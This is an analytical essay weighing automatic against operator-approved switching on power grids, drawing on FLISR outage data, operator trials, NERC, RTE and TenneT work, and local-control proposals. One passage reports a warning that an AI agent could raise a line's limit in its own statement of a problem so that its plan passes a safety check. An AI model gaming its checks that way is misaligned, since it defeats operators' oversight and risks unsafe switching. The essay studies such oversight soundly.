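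In July, China Southern Power Grid (2026) demonstrated its latest AI agent, which plans distribution networks but does not switch equipment. It drafts a plan, with a risk assessment and a proposed layout, in ten minutes.

### Measurements from American utilities

The broadest American evidence is the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014). Five utilities and their operating companies ran seven projects and recorded 266 FLISR operations between April 2013 and March 2014. FLISR reduced the number of customers interrupted by up to 45% per outage and customer-minutes of interruption by up to 51%. The department describes these figures as both "on average" and "up to", so it is unclear whether they are typical results or the best ones.

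In some of the operations the software did the switching by itself, and in others an operator started it remotely. The fully automatic operations usually avoided more customer-minutes of interruption. This comparison bears most directly on whether operators should be taken out of routine decisions, but no utility could handle the same fault both ways, and each chose its own mode. A utility that trusts its software to act alone may also have more switches, better communications or simpler feeders, any of which would shorten outages too.

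Pacific Gas & Electric spent $194 million to put fault location, isolation, and service restoration (FLISR) equipment on about 30% of its circuits. T&D World reports that this avoided an estimated 391 million customer-minutes of outages, worth $828.8 million. Alabama Power estimates that its systems have spared more than a million customers a sustained outage. These benefits all depend on estimates of what would have happened without the equipment.

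EPB, the city-owned utility in Chattanooga, Tennessee, serves about 174,000 homes and businesses and had 1,200 automated switches in service by spring 2012. In *Chattanooga Electric Power Board Case Study*, Glass, Melin and colleagues (2015) measured the switches' effect with three standard indices. Glass worked for the utility, and the other researchers worked for Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Their figures leave out major storms.

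| Index | What it measures | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIFI | Sustained interruptions per customer per year | 1.42 | 0.69 |
| SAIDI | Minutes without power per customer per year | 112 | 61.8 |
| CAIDI | Minutes per interruption | 78.9 | 89.6 |

The equipment cost $48.4 million, not counting the fibre-optic network that connects it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *ICE Calculator Case Study Overview* spreads this over 20 years at a 9.7% cost of capital, which gives $5.6 million a year. It compares that with the $26.8 million a year in losses that customers avoid, estimated from surveys of what outages cost them. Nearly all of this benefit goes to businesses. The 151,000 households together gain about $0.6 million a year, or roughly $4 each.

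The utility predicted a 40% cut in outage minutes before it built the system, and SAIDI fell by 45% afterward. Automation probably accounts for most of that drop, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes, such as milder weather.

EPB based its predicted benefit on the number of automated switches, and the calculation did not depend on whether a person approved their movements. The utility planned an average of seven switches per feeder. It reasoned that a fault on the main line would then cause about one seventh as many customer-minutes of outage as before, and that the six sevenths avoided made up 40% of all its outage minutes.

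### Outages too short to count

American utilities generally follow the IEEE 1366 standard, which defines an interruption as sustained only if it lasts more than five minutes. A two-second outage therefore does not count toward any of the three indices.

In Chattanooga, the frequency of interruptions halved, but their average length rose by more than ten minutes. This differs from the pattern T&D World expects, in which automation clearly lowers the duration indices and less clearly lowers the frequency index. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory explains that automation tends to remove the shorter and easier outages, so those that remain are longer on average.

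Leaving out interruptions shorter than five minutes could make automation look better than it is, but the effect on total minutes is small. SAIFI fell by 0.73 interruptions per customer per year. Even if every one of those had become an outage of just under five minutes, the uncounted time would be about 3.7 minutes a year (0.73 × 5), compared with a measured saving of 50.2 minutes. The fall in frequency deserves more caution. Some customers kept their power because a switch between them and the fault opened in time, but others still lost it briefly, and even a two-second interruption can stop a factory's machines.

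The five-minute rule also distorts any comparison between automatic and approved switching. If an operator restores supply in three minutes, the indices don't count the interruption, so the operator appears to do as well as software that takes two seconds. If the operator takes six minutes, the entire interruption counts. The two Shenzhen times fall on either side of the five-minute limit.

### What the operator's approval costs

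As in the example of the four-section feeder, most of these savings come from no longer sending crews to operate switches by hand. They are little help in deciding whether an operator should approve the switching, because a company can use automated switches and still require approval.

During a storm in Chattanooga on 5 July 2012, 32,043 customers had a sustained outage. Glass and colleagues estimate that 72,622 would have had one without automation. They also credit automation with saving 4.9 million customer-minutes of interruption, or 29% of the total.

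They assumed that these customers would otherwise have waited 16.8 hours, the time ten crews would need to work through the 56 feeders the storm hit, at three hours each. But that is roughly when the crews would finish the last feeder, and most customers would have had power back sooner. The assumption doesn't fit the published totals either. If 40,579 customers had each waited 16.8 hours, they would have lost about 41 million minutes, over eight times the saving the researchers report. Their $23.2 million estimate of the benefit for the storm is therefore hard to rely on.

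The researchers also counted every outage under five minutes as an automatic restoration, which credits the software with some work done by people. They note in a footnote that when some circuits failed to restore automatically, a dispatcher reviewed the options and switched them remotely, generally in two to three minutes.

That footnote allows a rough estimate of the effect of requiring approval. If all 40,579 customers had waited three minutes for a dispatcher, they would have lost about 122,000 customer-minutes of service, or 2.5% of the reported saving.

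Advocates can reply that this leaves out the queue in a storm. If all 56 feeders had failed together and one dispatcher had spent three minutes on each, the last would have waited 168 minutes and the average wait would have been about 85. With customers spread evenly over the feeders, the delay would have been 3.5 million customer-minutes, around 70% of the saving. Four dispatchers working in parallel would have reduced the loss to about 18%. Real faults spread out over the hours of a storm, so these figures are upper limits, but they show that how much of the saving is lost to approval depends mostly on how many decisions each operator faces at once. This is the advocates' best evidence, and it combines the premises about delay and workload. It also suggests a compromise in which the software acts alone only when the queue grows.

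### Fixed rules and learned control

The Chattanooga switches and the systems in the Department of Energy's study used switching logic that engineers had written. Their record supports automation without operator approval, at least for simple faults. It does not support the same for a controller that has learned its responses from data, because engineers cannot check its logic in the same way.

There is much less evidence for learned control of live equipment. Diao and colleagues tested their voltage controller on a simulated grid with 14 nodes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the few existing prototypes of the kind they propose act only on simulators. In transmission control rooms, a tool called GridOptions suggests several plans for relieving an overloaded line. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), the tool works only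 in a mode where the operator keeps full control. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission funds AI tools both to manage grid operations and to support operators in real time.

An advocate could accept all this and say that fixed rules are good enough for routine faults. That position is reasonable, but it supports removing operators more than it supports replacing them with AI. Zhang and colleagues would object that rules cover only single tasks, while dispatchers are overwhelmed by the work of deciding what the task is. They may be right about the workload, but deciding what the task is doesn't look much like a recurring choice with a known set of responses, so a controller that took it over would be doing more than routine work.

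### Wrong actions

The software's speed does not show how often it switches wrongly. Deaver says there is no standardised procedure for testing the performance of FLISR. EPRI is developing models and test cases so that companies can look for failures before they install a system. Until these are ready, each company judges its software by its own tests, and nobody can compare the error rates of two products, or of a product and an operator.

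The closest thing to an experiment is a study from Sandia National Laboratories, *Improving Grid Resilience through Informed Decision-making (IGRID)* (Burnham, Stamber and colleagues, 2016). Six operators from Green Mountain Power, a utility in Vermont, each worked through five outages on a simulator of their own network. In three of the outages, software proposed a restoration plan that the operator could accept or reject. The operator had no such help in the other two. A former operator played the repair crews and other callers over the phone.

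The plans did not clearly speed up restoration. This is weak evidence against automation, because the outages handled with plans differed from those handled without them, the operators were new to the software, and the researchers had to discard three of the 30 runs. Burnham and colleagues say the sample was too small for statistical analysis.

The operators' behavior is more informative. In most cases they used the proposed plan as a guide and did the switching by hand. Some sent crews to switches they could have operated remotely. One checked with the crews before restoring each block of customers, while another took nearly the same total time but restored many customers much earlier. The slowest participant was the only expert operator who knew that part of the network. Advocates can fairly point out that the delay from requiring approval includes all of this hesitation as well as the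 seconds it takes to press a button.

In one run, an error in the experiment caused the software to offer a plan from a different scenario, with switching at a location unrelated to the outage. The operator accepted the plan and took several minutes to notice and undo the changes. In automatic mode, the software would have carried out the same plan. Requiring approval did not prevent the mistake, which supports the advocates' case, but the operator did eventually catch it.

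Burnham and colleagues also worked through a hypothetical storm, using invented times. The software reroutes power around a first fault and onto the line where a second fault then occurs. An operator who expects more damage does better by waiting 40 minutes for the storm to pass and planning for both faults together. From their reading of the literature, they concluded that FLISR dealt with faults one after another. A central controller that planned for several faults at once could avoid part of this problem, though it would still have to determine when to wait.

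Controllers with more freedom can fail in less obvious ways. Zhang and colleagues warn that an AI agent may change a problem that has no solution within the rules. For example, if no plan can restore every customer without overloading a line, the agent could raise the line's limit in its own version of the problem and find a plan that meets the new limit. A safety check that uses the altered limit would approve that plan. Zhang and colleagues propose an outside check on how the agent states the problem, in addition to checks on its actions. They would also grant more autonomy only on evidence from rare conditions, because thousands of uneventful hours are weak evidence of how the agent would handle an unusual event.

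The fifth premise also has a logical gap, because it compares the machine with people rather than with the machine checked by a person. Suppose that the software proposes a bad plan once in 100 faults and an operator working alone does so twice. The software is better than the operator, but if the operator catches half of its bad plans, the two together let through only one bad plan per 200 faults. Advocates would answer that operators also reject good plans and approve bad ones, as happened in Vermont. Nobody has measured how often operators do either on a working network.

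### A trial that would settle the point

A grid company could measure both by running one version of its FLISR software on one network and randomly assigning each week to automatic mode or approval mode. Live networks already use both modes, so the trial would expose customers to no new kind of risk. The software would always record its plan before any switch moved, and during approval weeks the operator could accept, change or reject that plan. Engineers would later compare each plan with what the repair crew found, without knowing which mode was used.

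The company would have to count minutes from the first second, because the five-minute rule would hide much of the difference between the modes. It would also count wrong actions, such as closing a switch onto a fault, overloading a neighbouring line, switching in the wrong place or energising a line while a crew worked on it. It should count good plans that operators rejected, too. It would need separate figures for storms, because approvals queue up then.

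A trial like this could measure the time saved fairly quickly, but measuring the rate of wrong actions would take longer because they are presumably rare. Even if the 266 operations in the Department of Energy's study had included no wrong actions, the true rate could still have been as high as about 1.1%, at 95% confidence. Distinguishing an error rate of 1% from one of 0.5% would take about 4,700 operations in each mode, or about 35 years at the pace of those five utilities.

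Companies could pool their records to shorten this. They would also learn from every plan that an operator changed or rejected, because the record shows what the software would have done alone. For the rarest cases they would need a simulator, far more than six operators, and EPRI's test cases once those exist. Researchers could replay identical outages in both modes, including two faults at once and a failed sensor, and include a few deliberately bad plans. If operators caught most of the bad plans and added only a few minutes per fault, the company would have good reason to keep requiring their approval. If they accepted bad plans as readily as the operator in Vermont did, the delay would bring little benefit.

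## The case for leaving the final decision to an operator

The operator in Vermont who accepted a plan meant for a different outage also noticed the mistake and undid it. People who want operators to keep the final decision care most about that recovery. Many of them agree that operators have too much to watch. They want AI to help by proposing actions, but they want a person to decide whether to take them.

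### NERC's white paper

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the grids of the United States and Canada, argued in a November 2024 white paper that operators should have the final input on actions that an AI system generates. It also warned against designs that treat people as hazards. Operators make errors, but they also catch them, and a designer who considers only the errors will remove the operators' ability to catch them too.

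NERC distinguishes three modes of AI use. In active control, the AI system operates equipment itself. As a co-pilot, it works on a task alongside the operator. In decision support, it supplies information, such as a forecast or a sorted list of alarms, and the operator decides what to do.

"Final input" is easy to apply to decision support, where only the operator can act, and to a co-pilot whose proposals need approval. It is harder to apply to active control, where the operator can do little more than set limits beforehand or reverse the action afterwards.

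NERC argues that machines and experts differ most in rare events. On an ordinary day, a trained model and an experienced operator will usually respond the same way, because both have learned from many similar cases. In an event unlike anything in its training data, the model may extrapolate badly, while the operator can reason from how the network works or call someone who knows more.

As a made-up example, suppose an operator reviews 2,000 proposals from an AI controller, catching half of the bad ones and wrongly rejecting 1% of the good ones. If one proposal in 1,000 is bad, the operator catches one bad proposal and rejects about 20 good ones. If one in five is bad, as might happen in a strange emergency, the operator catches 200 bad proposals and rejects 16 good ones. The veto is therefore very valuable in such an emergency, even though it is mostly a nuisance when bad proposals are rare.

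So the argument supports requiring operator approval in rare events much better than requiring it for routine decisions, which advocates of automation want to hand over. NERC's supporters can reply that nobody knows in advance which events will be unusual. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* describes earlier research on an alarm that calls the operator when the program's confidence is low, but the alarm helps only if that confidence falls in unfamiliar conditions.

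Experts can also be wrong. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a review of research on rerouting power by switching, cites a 2016 study of the PJM grid in the eastern United States. In that study, switching plans from optimisation software did better than plans based on operators' prior knowledge and offline studies.

NERC does not appear to have changed its position since 2024. Its latest work related to AI is about computing's electricity use. *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November 2026 NERC sent US federal regulators a proposal on reliability requirements for large computing loads.

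### The argument from the French grid

Researchers at RTE, the French transmission company, reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) argue that running a grid requires coordination, responsibility, accountability and explainability, and that only people can reasonably provide these "today". Their argument concerns transmission operators, whose work they describe as studying, planning and adapting rather than repeating prepared responses. Much of that work falls outside routine decisions as defined here, so a person could accept their argument and still let software make a routine decision such as restoring supply to a street.

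*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis, gives an example from a control room of TenneT, the Dutch transmission company, where Koster watched eight operators over two half-shifts. During the visit, the loading on one line rose to 110%, although the forecast had shown no problem. When it reached 120%, the operator tested two ways of rerouting the power, but neither relieved the line enough. Getting power stations to change their output would have taken too long, so the operator isolated a section of the grid. This removed the overload but meant that the grid might not survive the next failure. The operator then arranged for two producers to cut their output. The cause turned out to be a plant that had declared it would produce nothing but was producing 70 megawatts.

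A controller that relied on the declared schedule would have started with incorrect information about the system. The operator also knowingly gave up the N-1 margin for a while, and someone has to be able to explain that choice afterwards. Koster found that operators cross-check their systems before acting partly because they bear the responsibility.

Coordination is also a large part of the work. Operators speak to staff on site before moving a switch, because someone may be working nearby. They can ask or pay producers to reduce output, but can order them to do so only in an emergency.

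Software could still have done much of this. Koster notes that the operator largely followed a set sequence of checking values, trying switching and then turning to the power stations. A computer could also easily compare declared output with measured output, and Koster suggests automating such checks. The operator would then mainly have to decide whether to accept the extra risk.

Marot and colleagues' claims about the AI of 2020 are separate from what they hold in principle. They described AI as good at fast pattern recognition and poor at reasoning about causes, which was fair then. Current models can work through long chains of reasoning, so that part of the argument has weakened. Marot and colleagues also allow that some tasks "could eventually be automated away".

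The case for leaving the final decision to an operator rests on the principle that an assistant should strengthen operators, not replace them. Operators remain responsible for the system, so they need real control and regular practice, and watching automation is not enough. This is a view about how to organise responsibility, so a better model doesn't refute it. Whether the law requires the same arrangement is a separate question.

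### GridOptions

TenneT's GridOptions tool is the best-documented attempt to put this view into practice. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a program that helps operators relieve overloaded lines by rearranging substations. Opening a substation's coupler splits the substation in two and pushes power onto other lines. This costs far less than paying power stations to change their output, but there are too many possible arrangements for a person to try.

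The first version covers nine substations on part of the 110-kilovolt grid, where new solar parks have changed the flows. It allows at most three open couplers at once. Even so, if each substation could be split in ten ways, there would be 87,691 layouts. The program has to check them for every time step of the next day and for possible equipment failures. It first uses a simplified calculation of the flows, then discards layouts that overload a line and favours those that stay safe for many hours.

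From the remaining layouts it builds strategies, each of which gives a layout for every time step. It scores a strategy roughly like this:

cost = w₁ × line loading + w₂ × amount of switching + w₃ × open couplers

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each objective counts. A fully automatic controller would need fixed weights to choose one strategy. GridOptions draws many sets of weights at random, finds the best strategies under each set, and groups similar ones until about 20 to 30 are left. A full power-flow calculation then tests the remaining strategies, including for N-1 security, and the operator compares them in a table.

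This gives the operator something to decide even when every calculation is right. One strategy may leave more room on the lines while another needs less switching, and no formula can determine how much switching a little more room is worth. An advocate of automation could answer that the company should decide once, as policy, how to weigh the two, rather than leave it to whoever is on shift. That would work when the same trade-off keeps coming up, but less well when the operator knows something the program doesn't, which is one of the reasons Viebahn and colleagues give for leaving the choice to a person.

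The researchers report that fairly simple strategies often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. On one example day, the operators' preferred layout, with every coupler closed, would have left the grid without N-1 security for many hours. Switching two substations in the morning removed nearly all of the N-1 overloads. The researchers left a detailed analysis of many congested days to a later article, so it is hard to tell how typical this example is. The figures measure the quality of the plans and would be the same if the software carried them out by itself.

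Operators use GridOptions in a live control room to compare its proposals with their own judgement. Koster, whom Viebahn mentored at TenneT, said in 2025 that the tool was still at an early stage. NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, found similar tools partly developed and operational at 13 transmission companies in Europe, Asia and the United States, but considered the technology immature.

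### Assistants built on language models

GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, lets an operator or engineer use ordinary language to request a study. The review *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) groups it with systems that pass the calculation to established software. If someone asks what would happen if a certain line failed, for example, the language model turns the question into a command for a contingency-analysis program. The program calculates the flows, and the model puts the result into words.

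GridMind's numbers come from a tested solver, which removes one large source of error. The model can still ask for the wrong study, such as one on a neighbouring line, and the solver will return a correct answer to it. An operator who sees only the final sentence may not notice the mistake. The same review describes DrAgent, which shows its reasoning on a fault step by step so that operators can inspect it. GridMind is a research system, and the review does not present it as part of daily grid operation.

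The eGridGPT alarm tool has the narrower job of helping the operator see which alarms matter. Choi presented it in June 2026 as SEA-IT (SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool). The model runs on the grid company's own premises. Choi's talk included no results from a working control room, so the tool is best regarded as a trial.

A comparable assistant, aLLarMa, ranks alarms and answers plain-English questions about them, and EPRI (2026) offers it free for testing. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), by the Texas grid operator ERCOT, likewise describes machine learning as a way to give ERCOT's operators recommendations in real time.

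State Grid's branch in Jiaxing, in eastern China, reports that its assistant, Qihang, saves time, but this is the company's account of its own tool. Time savings are also easier to show than better decisions, and an assistant could save many hours on paperwork and lookups without improving any switching orders.

Of these assistants, GridOptions has the clearest record of use by operators on shift, though that record is mainly its developers' account and one short visit. This is enough to show that advisory AI can work in a control room, but not that leaving the final decision to a person makes the grid safer, because nobody has compared GridOptions with a version that acts alone.

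### Whether approval costs too much time

Every approval adds delay, as advocates of automation object, but for congestion on transmission lines the delay is small compared with the time spent searching for a plan. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) reports that the manual search takes about 45 minutes in Germany and that operators in Belgium try to finish in under 30. If a program found a plan in five minutes and the operator took ten to review it, the German operator would still save 30 minutes.

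The operator's review may also include checks that the software has not done. The program in that paper checks the steady power flows that would follow each failure. Checking short-circuit currents and stability as well would take too much computing, so the researchers rely on operators to do further studies where necessary. Removing the operator would remove some of the safety checks.

Operators can also approve a plan early. They use GridOptions the evening before, when waiting an hour for a result does no harm, and a plan approved then causes no delay the next afternoon. But the forecast may be wrong by then. Koster's operators complained that new forecasts arrived only every one to three hours and quickly went out of date.

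These answers don't work as well for restoring supply after a fault. Operators can't know the evening before that a tree will fall on a line, and in a storm, decisions back up while they wait for approval. A company could have its operators approve a set of responses in advance and let the software choose among them when a fault occurs. But many advocates of automation are asking for this same arrangement, so the two sides would then disagree mainly about how many responses to approve in advance.

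### Whether operators would just press "OK"

The other main objection is that operators can come to approve decisions out of habit. If the software is right 200 times in a row, the operator may stop checking, and approval then adds delay without protection. Experiments on automation bias provide evidence about how often this happens. People who favour a final human decision also take this danger seriously. Marot and colleagues list over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms, and CIGRE warns that with less human oversight, people can end up understanding less about how AI-driven decisions affect the grid.

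Their main answer is to change what the operator sees. An operator given a single recommendation can simply accept or reject it, so GridOptions shows several plans with the advantages and drawbacks of each, which the operator then has to compare. This approach is called evaluative AI. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, co-written by staff of RTE and TenneT, suggests two further features. Operators could enter their own plan and compare it with the program's, and the program could alert them when it recommends something they have not seen before. The current version of GridOptions has neither feature.

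This design is sensible, but it has not been shown to prevent over-reliance. Viebahn and colleagues report how much the plans relieve the lines, but not how often operators catch a bad plan. An operator can also habitually choose the top row of a table.

Comparing several plans guards against careless approval, but it also takes longer than pressing a button. TenneT faced a similar problem. A new set of strategies every day could have overloaded its operators, who need to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before they use it, so the first deployment used a fixed shortlist, updated about once a month. Operators have time for a careful comparison when they plan the next day in the evening, but the safeguard works least well when delay matters most, such as when an operator is dealing with 50 faulted feeders.

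Zhang and colleagues point out that present rules authorise single actions, whereas an AI agent pursues a goal through many actions. An operator might reasonably approve each of 30 switching steps without approving their combined result. A better screen would not solve this problem. To keep the final decision in any useful sense, the operator would also have to approve the agent's goal and limits.

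### Permanent rule or temporary stage

Supporters of leaving the final decision to an operator differ on how long this should last. NERC treats it as a design principle and sets no end date. The RTE researchers want humans to remain responsible but expect operators to lose some tasks. The framework that RTE and TenneT staff helped to write treats the present arrangement as a step. It also allows for joint decisions, in which both the AI system and the operator can act, and for full AI control, in which the operator directs automatic functions and ideally does not need to intervene. TenneT could explore these modes only after GridOptions had proved reliable, robust and explainable enough.

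Practitioners elsewhere expect a similar progression. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026. The interviewees described people approving the AI's work now (human in the loop) and expected a move to supervising it (human on the loop) as confidence grows. But the study is about generative AI in software. Two of the 18 worked in energy, one on underwater vehicles and the other for a renewable energy provider, and none is listed as a grid operator. The researchers also argue that the AI's authority should match an organisation's means of checking it, and that more autonomy is not always better.

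Suppliers also tend to see keeping a human operator involved as a temporary stage. Marc Spieler, a manager at Nvidia, which sells the hardware that more automation would need, told Utility Dive that people will remain in the loop "for now".

For single tasks, the final human decision therefore seems to be a temporary stage, even to many who defend it. Responsibility for the whole grid is different, because it would not pass to a program however reliably the program handled switching.

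The framework does not set a figure for how reliable GridOptions must become before it may do more. A company could count how often its operators accept the program's plans, as the Illinois utility in effect did before it switched to automatic mode. But operators who approve out of habit produce the same record as operators who check every plan and find it good, so the company could mistake habitual approval for evidence that approval is no longer necessary. To avoid this, the company could have operators record their own choice on a sample of cases before they see the program's plan.

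## The case for many local controllers instead of one central controller

Some engineers doubt that either an automated system or a human operator should control the grid from a centre. They would place controllers close to the equipment, give each a small part of the grid, and have neighbouring controllers coordinate. They argue that a central computer can't keep up with millions of small devices, and that if a single controller fails, loses its connections or comes under an attacker's control, the whole region would be affected at once.

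### Autonomous energy grids

The most ambitious proposal for local control is called autonomous energy grids and comes from researchers at the US National Laboratory of the Rockies, formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory. Central dispatch developed when a grid had at most a few thousand power stations to control. A region with many solar panels, batteries, car chargers and controllable heating systems may have millions of devices that can change their output or consumption within seconds. A central computer would have to collect all their readings, calculate a plan and send commands before conditions changed again.

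The laboratory proposes dividing the grid into cells arranged in layers. Each cell's controller manages the devices inside it and passes up only a summary, such as how much the cell could raise or lower its consumption. The next layer treats the whole cell as one flexible device. If each controller handles 100 units, a million devices need 10,000 neighbourhood controllers, 100 district controllers and one regional controller, which receives only 100 summaries.

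People choose the goals and limits beforehand, but no operator approves the settings. The laboratory has tested the approach mainly in simulations and in field trials far smaller than a regional grid, including one in a few homes at Basalt Vista, a housing development in Colorado.

The argument about computing power has become weaker. China Southern's model simulates 8,760 operating conditions in an hour, or one about every 0.4 seconds. Simulating a condition is easier than choosing settings for millions of devices, so this doesn't refute the laboratory's argument, but faster computers keep raising the limit on what a central controller can compute. The argument about communication is stronger, because a faster computer doesn't help when the link to the equipment is broken.

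### How neighbouring controllers agree on a setting

Suppose three batteries along a feeder should share a job equally, each running at the same percentage of its capacity. Controller A can exchange messages only with B, and C only with B. They start at 90%, 30% and 30%. In each round, every controller moves its setting by a third of the difference from each neighbour:

new setting = old setting + ⅓ × (sum of the differences from its neighbours)

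| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 30 | 30 |
| 1 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 63.3 | 50 | 36.7 |
| 3 | 58.9 | 50 | 41.1 |
| 10 | 50.5 | 50 | 49.5 |

All three approach 50%, the average of the starting values, although A and C never communicate directly and no controller has the full list. Engineers call this a consensus algorithm. It works on any connected network if the steps are small enough, but long chains need many more rounds.

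An average is not always the right answer, because the grid also has limits. A common method is to add a price. A controller on the feeder measures the voltage and regularly updates a number that it sends to the devices:

new price = old price + α × (measured voltage − voltage limit)

The price can't fall below zero, and α sets how quickly it changes. If the limit is 105% of normal and the voltage is 107%, the price rises. Each solar inverter or battery then uses that price and its own costs to calculate how much reactive power to absorb or how far to cut its output. The price stops rising when the voltage is back at the limit. The devices don't have to share their costs, and the method responds to the measured voltage, so it can tolerate some errors in the network model.

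Both methods need several rounds of messages, so they are too slow to replace a relay but suit problems that develop over seconds or minutes. They also depend on communication, although over shorter distances than central control does. A controller that loses contact can keep its last setting or follow a fixed rule. Either is safe for a while, but the last setting becomes less suitable as the load changes.

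### Zone controllers on the French grid

RTE has been installing a less ambitious kind of local control. Each of its zone controllers manages a small group of substations on the lower-voltage part of the transmission network, where new wind and solar farms have used up the lines' capacity. When a line approaches its limit, the zone controller can operate switches, use a battery if the zone has one, or reduce the output of wind and solar farms. The control room still manages the wider grid.

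To see why speed is valuable, suppose a wind farm can produce 100 megawatts and is connected to the grid by two lines that can each carry 60 megawatts. If one line fails, the other has to carry everything. Without a fast controller, the operator has to hold the farm at 60 megawatts whenever it is windy to meet the N-1 rule. With one, the farm can produce 100 megawatts and drop to 60 only after a failure. The remaining line can withstand the brief overload because metal takes minutes to heat up.

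In this example, the gain comes from acting quickly and reliably after a rare event. A central controller could send the same command, but the 40 extra megawatts would then depend on the link to the control centre working when a line fails, which is a good reason to keep the decision in the zone.

Relays, generator governors and the State Grid system in Urumqi are simpler forms of local control than the French controllers, which manage several substations and choose among different kinds of action.

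### How often control centres lose their systems

North America has good records of how often central systems fail. NERC collects reports of control centres that lose part or all of their energy management system (EMS) for at least 30 minutes. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) counts 521 such events between October 2013 and April 2019, or about 93 a year. It also examines 220 events from 2018 to 2020, which lasted a median of about an hour.

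A later edition, published in NERC's *Agenda Reliability and Security Technical Committee* (2024), covers 263 events from 2019 to 2023, which lasted 73 minutes on average. The drop to about 53 a year exaggerates the improvement, because since April 2019 the mandatory reporting standard has covered only complete losses of monitoring or control, so companies report fewer partial ones. Many companies have also hired round-the-clock support teams that fix some failures before they reach 30 minutes.

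The causes differ between a complete loss and a loss of the software that does state estimation and contingency analysis:

| Cause | Complete loss of monitoring or control | Loss of state estimation or contingency analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 31 | 49 |
| Communications | 49 | 10 |
| Maintenance | 39 | 27 |
| Building or power supply | 21 | 3 |
| Total | 140 | 89 |

The other 34 events involved links to substations, data from neighbouring control centres or automatic generation control. The table suggests that communication failures would most often cut a central controller off from the grid, while software and modelling errors would most often leave it connected but without a usable calculation.

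A small fault can leave a company unable to monitor or control its grid. According to NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025), some companies ran their EMS at one control centre while the operators worked at another, and lost both monitoring and control when the link between the two failed. An expired software licence caused some of these failures. Another company replaced a broken satellite clock, set up the time signal incorrectly and lost its view of the whole grid. NERC also warns that two communication lines from different suppliers may pass through the same hub, which is then a single point of failure.

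These failures also occur outside North America. *Multiple incidents impacting NEM SCADA* (2024), by the Australian market operator AEMO, covers incidents between January 2021 and November 2023.

None of the North American events from 2018 to 2024 disconnected a generator, a transmission line or a customer, and supporters of central control can fairly cite this record. Relays and governors kept working, and operators in neighbouring control rooms monitored part of the affected area. Companies sent staff to substations to read instruments and operate switches, and some companies also stopped all planned switching until the system returned.

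But these systems mainly inform people, who make the decisions. If a central AI controller made the routine decisions, losing it would also stop the restoration of supply after faults. The company would again need staff to take over, and they might no longer be able to.

### Backup control centres

NERC's mandatory standard EOP-008-2 requires companies that run the transmission grid to have a plan for losing their main control centre. They must have a backup that is fully working within two hours and does not depend on the main centre, and they must test the plan every year.

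The two-hour deadline for the backup is longer than most of the failures in NERC's records. Failures from 2020 to 2024 lasted 77 minutes on average, so the main system would often be working again before the deadline. The rule is most useful after an event such as a fire, which puts a building out of use for days. For shorter failures, companies rely on duplicate computers and links. NERC's standards require the main centre to have duplicate data connections that follow different routes, and require companies to test them.

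A two-hour changeover is acceptable when the grid can run for a while without central decisions. A company that made a central controller responsible for restoring supply would need a much faster changeover, with a second copy of the controller running all the time.

### Why extra copies help less than expected

A central controller that is available 99.95% of the time is down for about 4.4 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If a second copy is equally reliable and fails independently, both are down at the same time for 0.0005 × 0.0005 of the year, or about 8 seconds.

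That result depends on independence. Two copies usually run the same software, receive the same updates and read the same measurements. Let U be the share of time that one copy is down, and let β be the share of that downtime whose cause affects both copies. Then:

shared downtime ≈ βU + ((1 − β)U)²

If β is 5%, the first term is about 13 minutes a year and the second is about 7 seconds, so shared failures cause nearly all the downtime.

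A third copy of the controller, like the one the Bonneville Power Administration uses for its protection scheme, would remove most of the 7 seconds of downtime from independent failures but none of the 13 minutes from failures that hit every copy at once. Reducing β, the share of failures that hit every copy, from 5% to 1% would remove more than 10 of those minutes. A company would therefore reduce downtime more by writing the second controller independently, or by updating one copy a week before the other, than by buying more copies of the same program.

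The 5% is an assumption, as NERC's data don't include a figure for it. The data suggest it is not negligible, because software and maintenance caused half of the complete losses between 2019 and 2023, and a bad update or wrong setting can easily reach both copies. The 99.95% is also an assumption. NERC calculates an EMS availability of 99.992% for 2020 to 2024, or about 42 minutes of downtime a year, but this excludes failures shorter than 30 minutes. With NERC's figure and the same β, shared downtime would be about two minutes a year.

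A system also counts as available when its output is wrong, as happened with the alarms before the 2003 blackout in North America. *Situational Awareness*, by ReliabilityFirst, one of NERC's regional bodies, similarly says that control systems need to be accurate as well as running 99.99% of the time.

Suppose a region has 1,000 zones and every controller is available 99.95% of the time. Each zone goes without automatic decisions for 4.4 hours a year, whether it has its own controller or shares a central one. With local controllers, however, the failures happen at different times, so on a typical day the company only has to send crews to one or two zones. If a central controller failed during a storm, the company would need crews in all 1,000 zones at once, which it could not provide.

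This advantage is also much smaller if the local controllers are all copies of one another. If all 1,000 run the same program and install the same update overnight, a single error can stop them all. *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), describes this as a common-mode risk, in which organisations that look independent share a weakness because they use the same model, data or supplier.

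### A valuable target

A central controller with authority to act is also attractive to attackers. Someone who breaks into it can operate switches and use every other power the company has given it, whereas someone who breaks into a system that only gives advice still has to mislead an operator.

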